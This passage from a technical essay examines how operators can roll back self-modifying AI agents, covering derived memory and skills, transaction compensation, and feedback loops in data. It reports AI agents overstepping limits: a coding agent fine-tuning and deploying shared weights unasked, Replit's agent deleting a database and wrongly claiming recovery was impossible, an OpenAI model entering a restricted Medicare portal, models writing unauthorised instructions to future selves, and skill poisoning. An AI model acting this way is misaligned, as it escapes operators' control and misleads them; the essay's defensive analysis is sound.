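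Restoring a checkpoint should do better in this setting. The fault was in the harness, and the agents wrote no insecure code on a related set of tasks before they were run on the corrupted benchmark. Returning to a starting version would therefore remove the bad tool or instruction. But the operator would have to go back far enough. In SICA and Hyperagents, the instruction appeared within the first three generations and remained after several more on the clean benchmark. An operator who picked a version because its most recent benchmark was clean would restore the fault. If the corrupted benchmark stayed in use, the restored agent would probably develop the fault again, as happened in repeat runs of both systems.

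Approval records would not have identified the bad edit either. SICA sends proposed changes to a committee of three language-model reviewers, which approved the instruction. In one run, the agent flagged the instruction as a security problem and proposed softening it, but the reviewers asked only for simpler wording, and the instruction stayed.

The fault was easier to find than the one in Thompson's case because it was in plain view. Roesner and Kohno note that ordinary security analysis of the evolved agents would have found it. The operator needs to inspect each version's contents, because neither a version's place in the sequence nor its approval shows that it is free of faults.

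### Skills and summaries that outlive their source

Once the operator has found the bad item, they can delete it and keep everything else if the agent has built nothing from it. Derived state is anything the agent made from an earlier item that still carries that item's influence after the item is gone, such as a summary, a skill or merged weights.

In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) measured how much information survives when an operator deletes a record but leaves the summary made from it. They compared matched pairs of agents in which one saw an invented secret, whose record they then deleted, and the other never saw it. After deletion, a single direct question recovered the secret from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, in about two thirds of cases, but never from an agent that had not seen it.

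Searching the memory for the deleted text would have found those summaries, because they repeated it word for word. In another test, the secret's parts remained in separate records, alongside a public rule for combining them. A search for the full secret would have found nothing, but three models reconstructed it in 62% to 99% of cases.

Skills can preserve behaviour in the same way. In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) planted records of harmful actions, presented as routine, among the experiences from which an agent extracts skills. They then ran 25 tasks meant to bring out the harmful behaviour. The agent selected a harmful skill on ten tasks while the planted records were present and on eight after they were deleted, which the paper reports as 80% persistence. With so few tasks, the difference could be chance, and the deletion may have had no effect. The study used one model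 and relied on an automated check to flag harmful skills. The agent did not carry out the actions on any live service.

The same study found that extraction made the harmful content much harder to recognise. A judge model flagged 98.5% of the planted records but only 11.4% of the skills that one system made from them. An operator who has found a bad record therefore can't rely on reading the skills to identify those made from it. Ying and colleagues recommend linking each skill to the records it came from, so that removing a record prompts a review of the skills made from it.

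With such links, the operator can compute what to withdraw. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) draws an arrow from item *u* to item *v* if the agent used *u* to make *v*. If *F* is the set of bad items, the operator withdraws *C*(*F*), which is *F* plus everything that can be reached from it by following the arrows.

Suppose the customer-service agent combined a bad refund note and a good delivery note into a weekly summary, and then wrote a skill from the summary. The operator withdraws the refund note, the summary and the skill. The agent can then rebuild the summary from the delivery note alone, and then the skill from the new summary. The order matters because a skill rebuilt from the old summary would still contain the fault. Zhao and colleagues withdraw every affected item before any rebuilding starts, so the agent cannot act on a bad item in the meantime. They put a rebuilt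 item into service only if it passes a check.

They also tested six existing memory systems, none of which was designed to do this. After a source was deleted, corrected or made obsolete by an interface change, these systems left 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected items available to the agent. With Zhao and colleagues' method, the figure was zero. Saleh and colleagues also recovered no secrets after removing or rebuilding every summary that drew on the deleted record. Both results depend on a complete record of what each item was derived from, which the experimenters had because they built the test systems. The results show that withdrawal works once the operator knows which items were derived from the source.

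The method also loses a lot of work. After deletions, Zhao and colleagues could restore only 22.4% of the descendants they had marked for possible repair on one benchmark and 5.1% on another. Many items could not exist without the deleted source.

An ordinary agent's record of sources will have gaps. Ding and colleagues observe that when a system condenses its memories into summaries and discards the details, it destroys the lineage that a later deletion would need to follow. Chen and colleagues conclude that a claim of recovery covers only the descendants the operator has found, and that the operator should say which stores remain unchecked. They also advise quarantining suspect items and recording their links before deleting anything, because hasty deletion can destroy the evidence.

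Links between items don't capture everything that a model adds while writing. *OpenAI’s models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) reports an OpenAI disclosure about models in training that summarise their work when they run out of room and then continue from the summary. Some wrote unauthorised instructions into those summaries. OpenAI found 27 such summaries in one training run, and at least one of the instructions changed later behaviour. A link from a summary to its sources would not explain an instruction that none of the sources contained, so the operator would have to compare the summary with them.

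Restoring a full checkpoint from before the bad item arrived avoids most of this tracing, because it removes every descendant that the checkpoint covers. This is a strong reason to prefer a full restore when the links are incomplete, even though it loses later edits.

### When undoing one agent forces others back

Fully restoring one agent does not undo what it has already passed to other agents. In *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (1978, first published in 1975), Randell addressed this problem for conventional programs that exchange messages, aiming for recovery from design mistakes as well as hardware failures. If programs save checkpoints independently, rolling one program back can force the others back step by step, possibly to the beginning. Computer scientists call this the domino effect.

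For example, a service agent saves a checkpoint every hour on the hour and sends a note to a billing agent at a quarter past. The billing agent saves at half past and sends a note back at a quarter to. At 4:50 the operator finds a fault in the service agent.

1. The service agent returns to 4:00. This undoes the note that it sent at 4:15.
2. The billing agent has received that note, so it returns to its last checkpoint before 4:15, which is 3:30. This undoes the note that it sent at 3:45.
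3. The service agent's 4:00 checkpoint includes the 3:45 note, so it has to go back again, to 3:00. This undoes its note from 3:15.
4. The billing agent's 3:30 checkpoint includes the 3:15 note, so it returns to 2:30, and the pattern continues.

Both agents saved their work every hour, but neither has a checkpoint that agrees with any of the other's. Randell's remedy, called a conversation, coordinates the checkpoints. The programs save together before exchanging messages, communicate only within the group, and leave together once all have passed their tests. If one fails, they all return to the shared starting point, and nobody outside the group has received anything from them.

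The same problem can arise inside a single agent if the operator saves its memory and its skills at different times. A skill may depend on a memory that is missing from the nearest memory checkpoint, and a later memory may depend on that skill.

An operator of language-model agents will not always have to follow the chain to its end. The billing agent may work well even if it remembers a harmless note that the service agent no longer has any record of sending. Randell's approach assumes any message may have spread the error, because the system cannot tell which ones did. With a record of sources, the operator can check whether the billing agent based anything on the faulty note, and stop there if it didn't.

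### A coding agent that replaced its own model

Systems that share a model are linked even if they never exchange a message. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (2026), from the AI security research company Irregular, describes an experiment with a coding agent and an application that the agent maintained. Each ran on its own instance of the same open-weight model, and both instances loaded their weights from the same checkpoint.

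The application translated plain-language requests into an invented query language and initially got none of the test queries right. Irregular told the coding agent that users were receiving incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. The instruction did not mention training or replacing the model, but the agent had access to the weights and training tools and could deploy a new version. It decided the shared model was the cause, fine-tuned it and deployed the new version. Future instances of the coding agent would therefore run on the new model too.

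Agents proposed fine-tuning more often when they had training tools and access to the weights, and less often when the application had an obvious fix. Capable models proposed it without any hint in the task, but they completed the whole update less reliably.

Irregular also showed that such an update could do more than fix the queries. In one demonstration, the new model absorbed sensitive information and later reproduced it without access to the source. In another, it no longer refused something it had previously learned to refuse. Both changes affected every service and agent that used the model.

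This makes rollback harder. The operator may have a full history of the application's code but no reason to suspect the weights, since the task was an ordinary repair. Restoring the old weights would also bring back the application's wrong answers, unless the operator first gave each job its own model. And if the operator asks the coding agent to investigate, it will do so using the altered model, so, as with Thompson's compiler, the operator needs a tool that neither runs on the altered model nor was built with it.

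### Who holds the copies and the record

An agent that can write to its own checkpoints could overwrite the last clean version by mistake, even if it isn't hostile. Chen and colleagues recommend keeping recovery records, audit logs and the credentials used to enforce the rules outside the agent's write access. They don't think these controls need to be hidden from the agent, and they note that hiding them would not be enough to protect them.

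If a store keeps a fixed number of versions, an agent can remove the clean ones even without permission to delete. When the limit is 30, it can push out every clean version by making 30 trivial edits. The operator can prevent this by setting the limit in days and marking some versions as permanent.

Irregular argues for one control on whether an agent may modify a model and a separate one on how the result is evaluated and approved. In its experiment, the coding agent could both train the model and deploy it. A safer arrangement would let the agent propose new weights, while a service outside its control stores the old ones and makes the switch.

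The record of sources is harder to keep outside the agent, because the agent's own model writes the summaries and skills. If the operator asks the model which notes it used, the record depends on the model's account. The harness can instead log every item in the model's context at each write. That log doesn't rely on the model's account but includes items that had no influence. If an agent reads all its earlier notes before writing each new one, every later note will count as a descendant of the first. Withdrawing the descendants of a bad early note would then remove almost as much as restoring an old checkpoint.

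The operator should also keep the original agent, from before any self-modification, and the weights it used for as long as the service runs. Restoring it would discard everything the agent has learned since, so it is a poor first choice for repair. It is more useful for comparison, because the operator can run it beside a suspect version on the same tasks and look for behaviour that only the later version shows.

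## Actions outside the agent that cannot be taken back

In the refund example, a perfect restore of the agent leaves the refunds paid and the answers read. The third premise of the case for rollback is that the operator can reverse such effects, but many of them can't be reversed. Engineers have worked on this problem for decades, mostly for banks, airlines and mail servers, and many of their lessons apply to agents. But much of their theory assumes that a faulty system stops, whereas an agent with a bad prompt keeps acting.

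### Gray's three kinds of action

*The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) describes a transaction as a group of actions that either all take effect or none do. In a bank transfer, for example, the system must not debit one account without crediting the other. A transaction either commits, which makes its effects permanent, or aborts, and the system removes them.

Gray sorts actions by what the system has to do about them when a transaction aborts:

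- An unprotected action, such as writing to a temporary file, needs no undoing.
- A protected action, such as changing a database record, is one that the system can and must undo.
- A real action is one that nobody can undo. Gray's examples are operating a cash dispenser and an aeroplane's wing.

The system undoes protected actions using a log of old values. Gray compares the log to the string that Theseus followed out of the Labyrinth, which let him retrace his steps but could not bring back the Minotaur he had killed.

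Under Gray's rule for real actions, the system writes down the intended action and carries it out only when the transaction commits, so an aborted transaction leaves nothing to undo. The system also numbers these deferred actions so that it does not repeat any if it crashes partway through and restarts.

An agent restored to an earlier state may repeat actions it has already taken. Suppose the customer-service agent pays a legitimate $25 refund on Tuesday, and the operator then restores its memory to Monday's version. If the customer asks when the money will arrive, the agent will have no record of the payment and may well pay it again. The payment system could recognise a repeated request from a conventional program, because it would carry the same request number. But a language model might write a new request for $24, so the payment system should instead look for an earlier refund on the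 same order. The payment record has to be stored outside the agent so that restoring the agent's memory does not affect it.

### The output commit problem

*A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) describes a similar rule for programs that recover from crashes. The survey treats printers, cash machines and everything else beyond the system's control as a single process, the outside world, which receives messages but can never roll back. Before sending it a message, the system must make sure that it can recover the state from which it sent the message, whatever fails later, so that it never has to roll back past an output. Computer scientists call this the output commit problem.

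A program might tell a customer that a flight has one seat left, and then crash. If it saved its last checkpoint before it worked out how many seats were left, the restarted program may process the waiting bookings in a different order and tell the same customer that the flight is full. To prevent this, the program saves its state, or a log of the events that produced that state, before it answers. It also saves each incoming message before acting on it, because the sender may not be able to send it again.

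This delays every output slightly. For a conventional program, the delay is roughly the time it takes to write to a disk, usually milliseconds.

The delay can be that short because the survey covers only failures in which a process stops. A program that worked correctly until it crashed can safely return to any state it reached before the crash, so saving the state is enough. But an operator who discovers a bad prompt wants to go back to a point before the agent's answers. The state that produced those answers was already wrong, so saving it before each answer would only preserve the fault.

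An operator can therefore be sure of never rolling back past an output only if they know the agent was sound when it produced that output. Establishing this takes as long as discovering a fault, which took five days in the refund example.

### Compensation

The alternative is to act now and make amends later if necessary. Gray's example is a travel agent who books a flight, a car and a hotel from different companies. Each company regards its booking as complete, so if the customer cancels the trip, the travel agent cannot abort the bookings and has to cancel each one with a new transaction. Gray proposes that every step should return the details of the compensating transaction that would reverse it, so that the system always has a list of the transactions to run. If all else fails, the compensating transaction can be a request for human help.

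In *Sagas* (1987), Garcia-Molina and Salem turned this arrangement into a guarantee. A saga is a long transaction split into a sequence of shorter ones, *T*₁ to *T*ₙ. Either all of them complete, or the system runs compensating transactions to amend those that did. If the saga fails after *T*ⱼ, the system normally runs the compensating transactions in reverse order, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁, where each *C*ᵢ compensates for *T*ᵢ.

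An ordinary transaction hides its changes until it commits, so nobody can act on a change that the system later removes. A saga exposes each step as soon as it finishes, so other people may have acted on it by the time the compensation runs.

Compensating for an action often leaves a state that differs from the original. Suppose a customer has $100 of store credit and the agent wrongly adds $25. The customer then spends $40, which leaves $85. If the operator resets the balance to $100, the customer gets the $40 purchase for free. Subtracting $25 instead leaves $60, the correct balance after the purchase. Gray notes that this works because additions and subtractions give the same result in any order, and that nobody knew how far the method generalised.

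Compensation can fail even for store credit. If the customer had spent $120 instead, subtracting $25 would leave a balance of −$20, and the customer would owe money for a purchase they could not have made without the mistake. Microsoft similarly warns software designers that other transactions may change the data before the compensation runs, and that compensation does not necessarily return the data to its starting state.

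Compensation, which means offsetting an action with a later one, does not erase the original action. In an example from *Enterprise Integration Patterns*, a catalogue of designs for connecting business software, reversing a bank transfer restores the balance but leaves two transfers on the record. If a letter is posted by mistake, the catalogue suggests phoning the customer and asking them to ignore the letter. The business has to decide whether that is good enough. The survey *Recovery within Long Running Transactions* finds many competing formal treatments of compensation but no accepted standard.

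### Sorting the customer-service agent's actions

An operator can sort an agent's actions by how reversible they are. An action is erasable if restoring the old value removes all of its effects. It is compensable if a new action can at least partly make up for it. It is final if no later action can restore what someone lost, although the operator may still owe an apology or a payment.

| What the agent did | Group | What the operator can do | What remains |
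|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote a reply that is still in the queue | Erasable | Delete it | Nothing |
| Added store credit that the customer has not spent | Compensable | Subtract it | Two entries on the account |
| Paid a refund to a bank card | Compensable | Ask for the money back | The refunds that customers keep |
| Cancelled a booking | Compensable | Book again | Perhaps a higher price or a worse seat |
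| Gave a customer the wrong departure time, and the customer missed the flight | Final | Apologise and pay for a new ticket | The missed event |
| Sent one customer's address to another | Final | Warn the first and ask the second to delete it | The second customer has seen it |

Actions become harder to reverse as time passes. The operator can correct a wrong departure time until the customer misses the flight, and can restore a booking until someone else takes the last seat. Finding the fault and rolling back quickly therefore stops new harm sooner and lets the operator repair more of the harm already done.

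Compensation can cost more than it recovers. If the average wrongful refund is $30, chasing each one takes $10 of staff time, and a quarter of customers repay, the company gets back $7.50 for every $10 it spends. It would also demand money from many people who did nothing wrong. The company might reasonably write off the loss.

The list of customers to contact has to come from a log outside the agent, because the restore may have erased the agent's own record of them. Microsoft also advises making each compensating step safe to repeat, since the compensation itself can fail halfway. "Mark credit number 4071 as reversed" is safe to repeat, but "subtract $25" is not, because each repeat subtracts another $25.

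### Rewind, repair and replay

An operator would ideally return to a time before the fault, fix it, and then have everything since happen again correctly. Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built a system that does something close to this for an e-mail server. It works in three steps:

1. Rewind restores all of the server's stored data to a point before the damage.
2. Repair lets the operator change anything, from one setting to the whole operating system.
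3. Replay runs the users' requests from the intervening period again, on the repaired server.

Restoring an ordinary backup would lose the mail that had arrived since. Replay recovers it because the system records what users asked for, such as "delete this message", rather than what the server did. A separate program between the users and the server makes this record, so a faulty server cannot corrupt it.

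Replay can contradict what users have already seen. If the operator repairs a spam filter, for example, a message that someone read yesterday may disappear. Brown and Patterson's system keeps a record, usually a short fingerprint, of what it showed each user and compares it with the result of the replay. If a message someone has read is now missing or different, the system adds a message to that person's mailbox with an apology, a description of the change and the reason for it. It ignores differences that nobody has seen, because most of them are the improvements that the repair was meant to produce.

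Users' own later decisions are harder to handle. A user may have deleted a message because of its content, which the replay may then change. The system cannot determine what the user would have done with the corrected message, so it typically cancels the deletion, notifies the user and lets them decide.

Brown and Patterson's system also handles mail that a misconfigured server wrongly rejects. It immediately notifies the sender that delivery has failed but that it will keep trying, and delays the final rejection, typically for four hours. If the operator fixes the server within that time, replay delivers the message. Once the final rejection has been sent, the system does not deliver the message even if it could, because the sender may have already acted on the rejection. Brown and Patterson do not try to unsend e-mail already sent over the internet.

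This method would work less well for the customer-service agent. The operator could rewind and repair the agent, then have it answer the last five days of conversations again. But if the repaired agent gives a different first answer, the customer's recorded reply may make no sense. Nearly every message in a conversation depends on the one before, whereas many requests to a mail server do not depend on one another in this way. Replay therefore can't reconstruct how the five days should have gone.

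It could still help the operator find the customers who need a correction. The operator would give the repaired agent only the opening message of each conversation, with its payment tool disconnected, and compare its answers with the originals. If chance differences were as common as in Wang and Qi's experiment (5%), 50,000 conversations would produce about 2,500 false alarms, which someone would have to separate from the real errors before sending any apologies.

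### What it costs to hold outputs back

Gray's rule is to let nothing out until it is certain to be right. An operator who followed it strictly might not need these other precautions, but would severely limit an agent that has to act to be useful.

Suppose a fault takes five days to discover, so the company holds every answer for five days. With 10,000 conversations a day, at least 50,000 are waiting at any time. A conversation in which the agent answers six times takes 30 days. If the company holds each answer for only an hour, the same conversation still takes six hours, and most customers would presumably give up and phone. Some tasks become impossible. For example, an agent that searches for flights needs the results of one search before it can choose the next, and the seat may be gone by the time it is allowed to book.

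Checking every answer in 10,000 conversations by hand instead would take 333 hours at two minutes per conversation, or one eight-hour day for about 42 people.

The delay may also prevent no harm. Let *λ* be the number of harmful outputs the agent produces each day, *d* the number of days the operator holds each one, and *τ* the number of days from the first evidence of the fault to its discovery. If a reviewer can find the fault by examining the held outputs, then *λ* × (*τ* − *d*) harmful outputs get out, or none if *d* is at least *τ*. But the operator can discover some faults only from people's reactions, such as customer complaints. Nobody reacts until the first output leaves on day *d*, so the operator discovers the fault on day *d* + *τ*. By then *λ* × *τ* harmful outputs have left, the same number as with no delay.

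Holding back outputs makes more sense for a few expensive actions whose faults are visible in advance. Suppose the company normally pays 300 refunds a day, averaging $40, for a total of $12,000, and the faulty version raises this to 1,500 refunds and $60,000. If the company holds refunds for one day and someone checks the total before releasing them, they will see the fivefold increase before the company pays any of the first day's refunds. Such a hold would probably have prevented most of the loss in the refund example, and honest customers would have waited one more day for money that often takes several days to reach a card anyway.

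A daily check like this would catch a sudden jump more easily than a gradual rise. Refunds that grow by 3% a day double in about 24 days, but no day looks very different from the one before.

The agent also has to tell the customer something while the refund is on hold. "Your refund is on its way" is itself an output that the company may regret. Brown and Patterson's provisional notice suggests a better answer, such as "I have requested a refund, and the company will confirm it tomorrow." The customer may still be disappointed, but the company will not have to take back a promise.

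So the objection holds for refunds but not for ordinary answers, which make up most of the agent's work. The operator has to limit the harm from those answers in some other way, such as releasing each new version to a few users first.

### Replit, Medicare and a German-language wiki

In three incidents from 2025 and 2026, AI agents affected systems that rolling back the agent would not have restored. None is known to have involved self-modification, but the limits on repair are the same whatever led the agent to act.

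In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted the live production database of a project belonging to one user, Jason Lemkin. According to Fortune (2025), the agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed months of work and that a rollback would not work. The agent was wrong, and Lemkin recovered the data. Fortune describes the recovery as manual, but Lemkin wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY that the rollback worked.

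Reverting the agent to an earlier prompt or model would not have recovered any of the data. Lemkin needed a copy of the database, and one had survived. The loss looked permanent but could be reversed, and the agent's account of it was unreliable. If Lemkin had believed the agent, the data might have stayed lost. An operator should check the storage system itself to find out what can be restored.

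Replit's rollback reverts database changes and the agent's conversation as well as code edits, according to a description quoted in The Stack. Going back to a point before the deletion would therefore also remove the agent's record of the deletion and any good data that users had added since that point.

Replit's response went beyond restoring data. SFist (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, offered Lemkin a refund as compensation and announced that the company would separate development databases from production ones. The separation was meant to prevent a recurrence by keeping an agent that is still developing a program away from that program's live data.

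In the Medicare incident, by contrast, the harm came from reading. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI research model entered a restricted statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). OpenAI's review found no evidence that the model had reached individual patient or client records (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said the government did not, at that stage, believe the agent had accessed personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

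Reverting the model might have stopped it from entering the portal again, if the earlier version would not have entered it too. OpenAI could also delete any copies of the files from its own systems. But the model would still have read the non-public files. Gray's scheme does not log reads, because reading a record leaves it unchanged. This is reasonable for protecting a database from corruption, but an agent's operator needs a log of reads to know what the agent has seen and whom to tell.

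The most useful repair available was to tell the agency responsible, but OpenAI did not do so until 10 September, 84 days after the access. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reported that the incident had also potentially compromised three other government systems. With earlier notice, the Australian government could have begun investigating whether it had much sooner, and no rollback could recover those 12 weeks.

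Also in 2026, OpenAI agents left material on an old German-language wiki. Reverting the agents would not have removed it, since a wiki stores its pages on its own server. Wiki software usually keeps earlier versions of each page, so a wiki's administrators, though not OpenAI, can often restore the old text in a few minutes. But an old site may have no one checking it. Search engines, archives and web scrapers may also have copied the pages before any cleanup, and restoring the wiki would not change those copies.

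## Data that carry the fault into later versions

After the operator restores the customer-service agent's prompt, memory and tests, the company still has five days of conversations in which customers with no valid claim received refunds and gave high ratings. If the restored agent learns from those records, it may well make the same change again. The fourth premise of the case for rollback is that the old version returns to the data and the users it suited. These records can make that premise false even if every customer behaves as before.

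### Direct and hidden feedback loops

In a feedback loop, a system's outputs change the data or people that its later inputs come from. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* describes two kinds that Sculley, Holt and colleagues met while maintaining such systems at Google. In a direct loop, a model influences the selection of its own training data. The refund agent is in one because it learns from its own conversations. In a hidden loop, two systems influence each other through the world. For example, one system may choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews. Changing either one affects what people click on, and the other learns from those clicks.

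Hidden loops complicate rollback because the operator usually restores only one of the systems. Suppose the company also has a fraud detector that learns from recent refunds. During the five days, the detector learns that refunds without evidence are normal. The operator restores the agent, but the detector now passes claims it would have flagged a week earlier. The operator may not know that the detector reads the refund records. Sculley and colleagues call such systems undeclared consumers and recommend access controls, which would at least give the operator a list of them.

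A system that has adapted to a fault can also go wrong when the fault disappears. Sculley and colleagues warn that if one model supplies badly calibrated numbers to another, the second has probably adjusted to them, so a silent correction can have sudden effects. A rollback can be such a correction. If a faulty agent marks every complaint as urgent, a program that assigns staff may learn to ignore the mark. After the rollback the mark is accurate again, but the program still ignores it and doesn't send staff to real emergencies first.

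### Models that change their own data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out a mathematical theory of direct loops. A prediction is performative if it changes the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A model can also affect outcomes by changing how applicants behave. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of customers who rearrange their finances to suit a credit model until the model no longer works.

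Ordinary machine learning assumes the data come from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed distribution with *D*(*θ*), the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters *θ*. They study what happens if the operator repeatedly retrains on the data that the last model produced. A model is performatively stable if this retraining gives back the same model.

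Whether retraining settles depends on two quantities. The quantity *ε* limits how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit, and *β*/*γ*, which comes from the shape of the loss function, limits how far the retrained model can move when the data change by one unit. Their product, *εβ*/*γ*, therefore limits how much of a disturbance remains after one round of retraining. Retraining converges to a single stable model if the product is below 1, but can fail to settle if it is 1 or above.

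This theory assumes that *D*(*θ*) depends only on the current model, so deploying the same model at two different times must produce the same data. Rollback would then be easy, because an operator who restored the old version would get the old data back at once.

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, drop that assumption. In their version the next distribution depends on the current distribution as well as on the model. They give a simple case in which a share *δ* of the data responds to the current model each round and the rest stays as it was:

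*d*ₜ = (1 − *δ*) *d*ₜ₋₁ + *δ* *D*(*θ*ₜ)

Memory makes retraining less stable. In one example, Perdomo and colleagues' condition would allow any sensitivity below 1, but retraining fails to converge above 0.5 once the data have memory.

### How long the altered data last

The same formula roughly estimates how long a fault survives in the data after a rollback. Suppose the agent learns from a log of fixed size, and each round the company replaces a random tenth of the log with new conversations, so *δ* = 0.1. The proper share of conversations that end in a refund is 3%. When the operator restores the old version, the log's share is 13%, a gap of 10 percentage points.

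If the restored version behaves exactly as it did before the fault, each new tenth of the log is clean, so each round multiplies the gap by *k* = 1 − *δ* = 0.9. After ten rounds, about 35% of the gap (0.9¹⁰) remains.

If the restored version learns from the log, it will copy some of the excess refunds into its new conversations. Let *c* be the fraction of the gap that it copies. Then *k* = 0.9 + 0.1*c*. If it copies half the gap, *k* = 0.95, and 60% of the gap is left after ten rounds. If it copies the whole gap, *k* = 1, and the gap never closes.

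| Rounds after the restore | Refund share in the log, no learning (*k* = 0.9) | Copies half the gap (*k* = 0.95) | Copies the whole gap (*k* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| 10 | 6.5% | 9.0% | 13% |
| 30 | 3.4% | 5.1% | 13% |

Summed over all later rounds, the excess harm from the leftover data is 1/(1 − *k*) times the starting gap, so raising *k* from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles it, from 10 times the gap to 20 times. If the agent exaggerates what it sees in the log, *c* is above 1 and the gap grows, even though the operator restored a version that used to work well.

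The operator should stop the restored version from learning until the log is clean, because that version already suited the original data and retraining on the altered log only moves it away from that fit. Retraining every round did reach equilibrium sooner than waiting for the data to settle in Brown and colleagues' simulation of loan applicants, but the lender there still had to find the stable model.

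These figures are based on the assumptions that the old version and its data were in balance before the fault and that *k* stays constant. Brown and colleagues concede that nobody has a clear way to verify such assumptions in practice. The operator can estimate *k* by measuring the gap after each round, but the estimate will be noisy. In a sample of 10,000 conversations, chance alone moves the refund share by about a third of a percentage point. After one round, the gaps for *k* = 0.9 and *k* = 0.95 differ by only half a point, so telling the two values apart would take several rounds.

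*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) goes further and lets the data depend in any way on the whole history of deployed models. It counts a sequence of models as stable if no single fixed model would have had a lower loss on the data the sequence produced. This standard is reasonable for a learning algorithm, but it gives little assurance to an operator who wants the old data back, because a service could meet it after a fault and never return to where it was.

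### Two stable states

In the worst case, the altered data keep the restored version behaving faultily indefinitely. Suppose the restored agent follows the log only when a practice looks common. If the log's refund share is below 8%, the agent grants refunds in 3% of conversations. If the share is above 8%, it takes generous refunds to be company policy and grants them in 13%. The log's refund share is then stable at either 3% or 13%, so if the faulty version left it at 13%, the restored agent keeps it there.

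Whether a rollback works depends on when it happens. The faulty version always grants refunds in 13% of conversations, so the share of faulty records in the log rises from 3% towards 13%. It reaches 7.7% after six rounds and 8.2% after seven. If the operator restores the old version after six rounds, the share is still below the 8% threshold and the log recovers without further intervention. After seven rounds, the restored version will itself raise the share to 13% unless the operator first removes enough faulty records to bring it below 8%.

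Brown and colleagues prove that there is only one stable state if the combined response of the data and the retrained model is gradual enough. The invented agent does not meet this condition because its behaviour jumps at 8%. Shao and colleagues tested a simulated service agent that was stable for 60 rounds before its safety suddenly collapsed. That result is consistent with such a threshold, but a single badly chosen refund would explain it equally well.

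### Predictive policing

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) gives a clear analysis of data that outlast their cause. It studies software that uses crime records to decide where to send officers. Officers discover crimes only where they go, so the software's decisions determine which new records it receives.

Ensign and colleagues modelled predictive policing with an urn that contains red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day the police draw a ball, visit the matching area and put the ball back. If they find a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. Suppose a visit finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. A fair division would send about 52% of patrols to B, but Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share tends to 100%.

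If the two areas have equal crime rates, the urn's final split is random rather than equal, with odds set by the balls it held at the start. The two areas of Oakland, California, with the most recorded incidents had 609 and 379. With those starting counts and equal crime rates, the first area would keep receiving about 62% of patrols when it should receive half. This is the case *k* = 1. Reinstalling the original software would not correct this, because the error is in the counts.

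Reports from residents do not depend on where the police go, so they reduce the problem without eliminating it. Based on estimates of actual drug use, the busiest Oakland area should have received 56.7% of the patrols split between it and the second busiest. If reports and police discoveries carry equal weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives it about 60%.

They also simulated PredPol, a commercial program, retraining it each day on the previous 180 days of incidents. Over 300 simulated years, its decisions varied wildly and did not settle at the correct rates. Dropping old records this way does not solve the problem, because they have already shaped which new ones the police collect.

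The proposed remedy is to filter the records before the software sees them. If the police visit an area 90% of the time, the operator discards 90% of the crimes that officers discover there. With this filter, the urn model approached the correct split, and PredPol's decisions fluctuated around it. These results come from mathematics and simulation, with no field trial, and they assume that officers who visit an area discover crime at its true rate.

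Even a filter that corrects for overly common records cannot supply ones that nobody collected. For five days the faulty service agent offered a refund at the first sign of a complaint, so the log from those days contains hardly any complaints that it resolved with an explanation or a replacement. Reweighting the log cannot show how well those responses would have worked.

### Model collapse and the value of original data

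Feedback also affects models that learn from text written by other models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), the researchers trained a small language model, OPT-125m, on encyclopaedia articles. They had it write a new dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Later generations were worse at predicting the original text. Given a passage about church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers call this degeneration model collapse.

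Rare cases disappear first. If a type of complaint occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a sample of 10,000 conversations will contain none about 37% of the time. A model trained only on that sample is unlikely to produce such a complaint, so the next dataset will probably lack it too.

When Shumailov and colleagues included a random 10% of the original data in every generation, performance fell only slightly. Those runs also trained for twice as many passes over the data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the original data.

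Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that collapse depends on throwing old data away. They trained small language models on simple children's stories. Errors grew when each generation's output replaced the previous dataset, but stayed level or fell when they added the output to all the earlier data, including the original stories. Image models still got worse when data accumulated, though much more slowly than when it was replaced.

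They could explain the difference exactly for linear models. After *n* rounds, the error is a constant multiplied by one of these:

- *n*, if each new dataset replaces the last one;
- 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*², if the datasets accumulate.

In round *i*, the new data make up 1/*i* of the total, so their random errors contribute 1/*i*² to the squared error. The second sum adds these contributions and never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten rounds, the multiplier is 10 for the first sum and 1.55 for the second.

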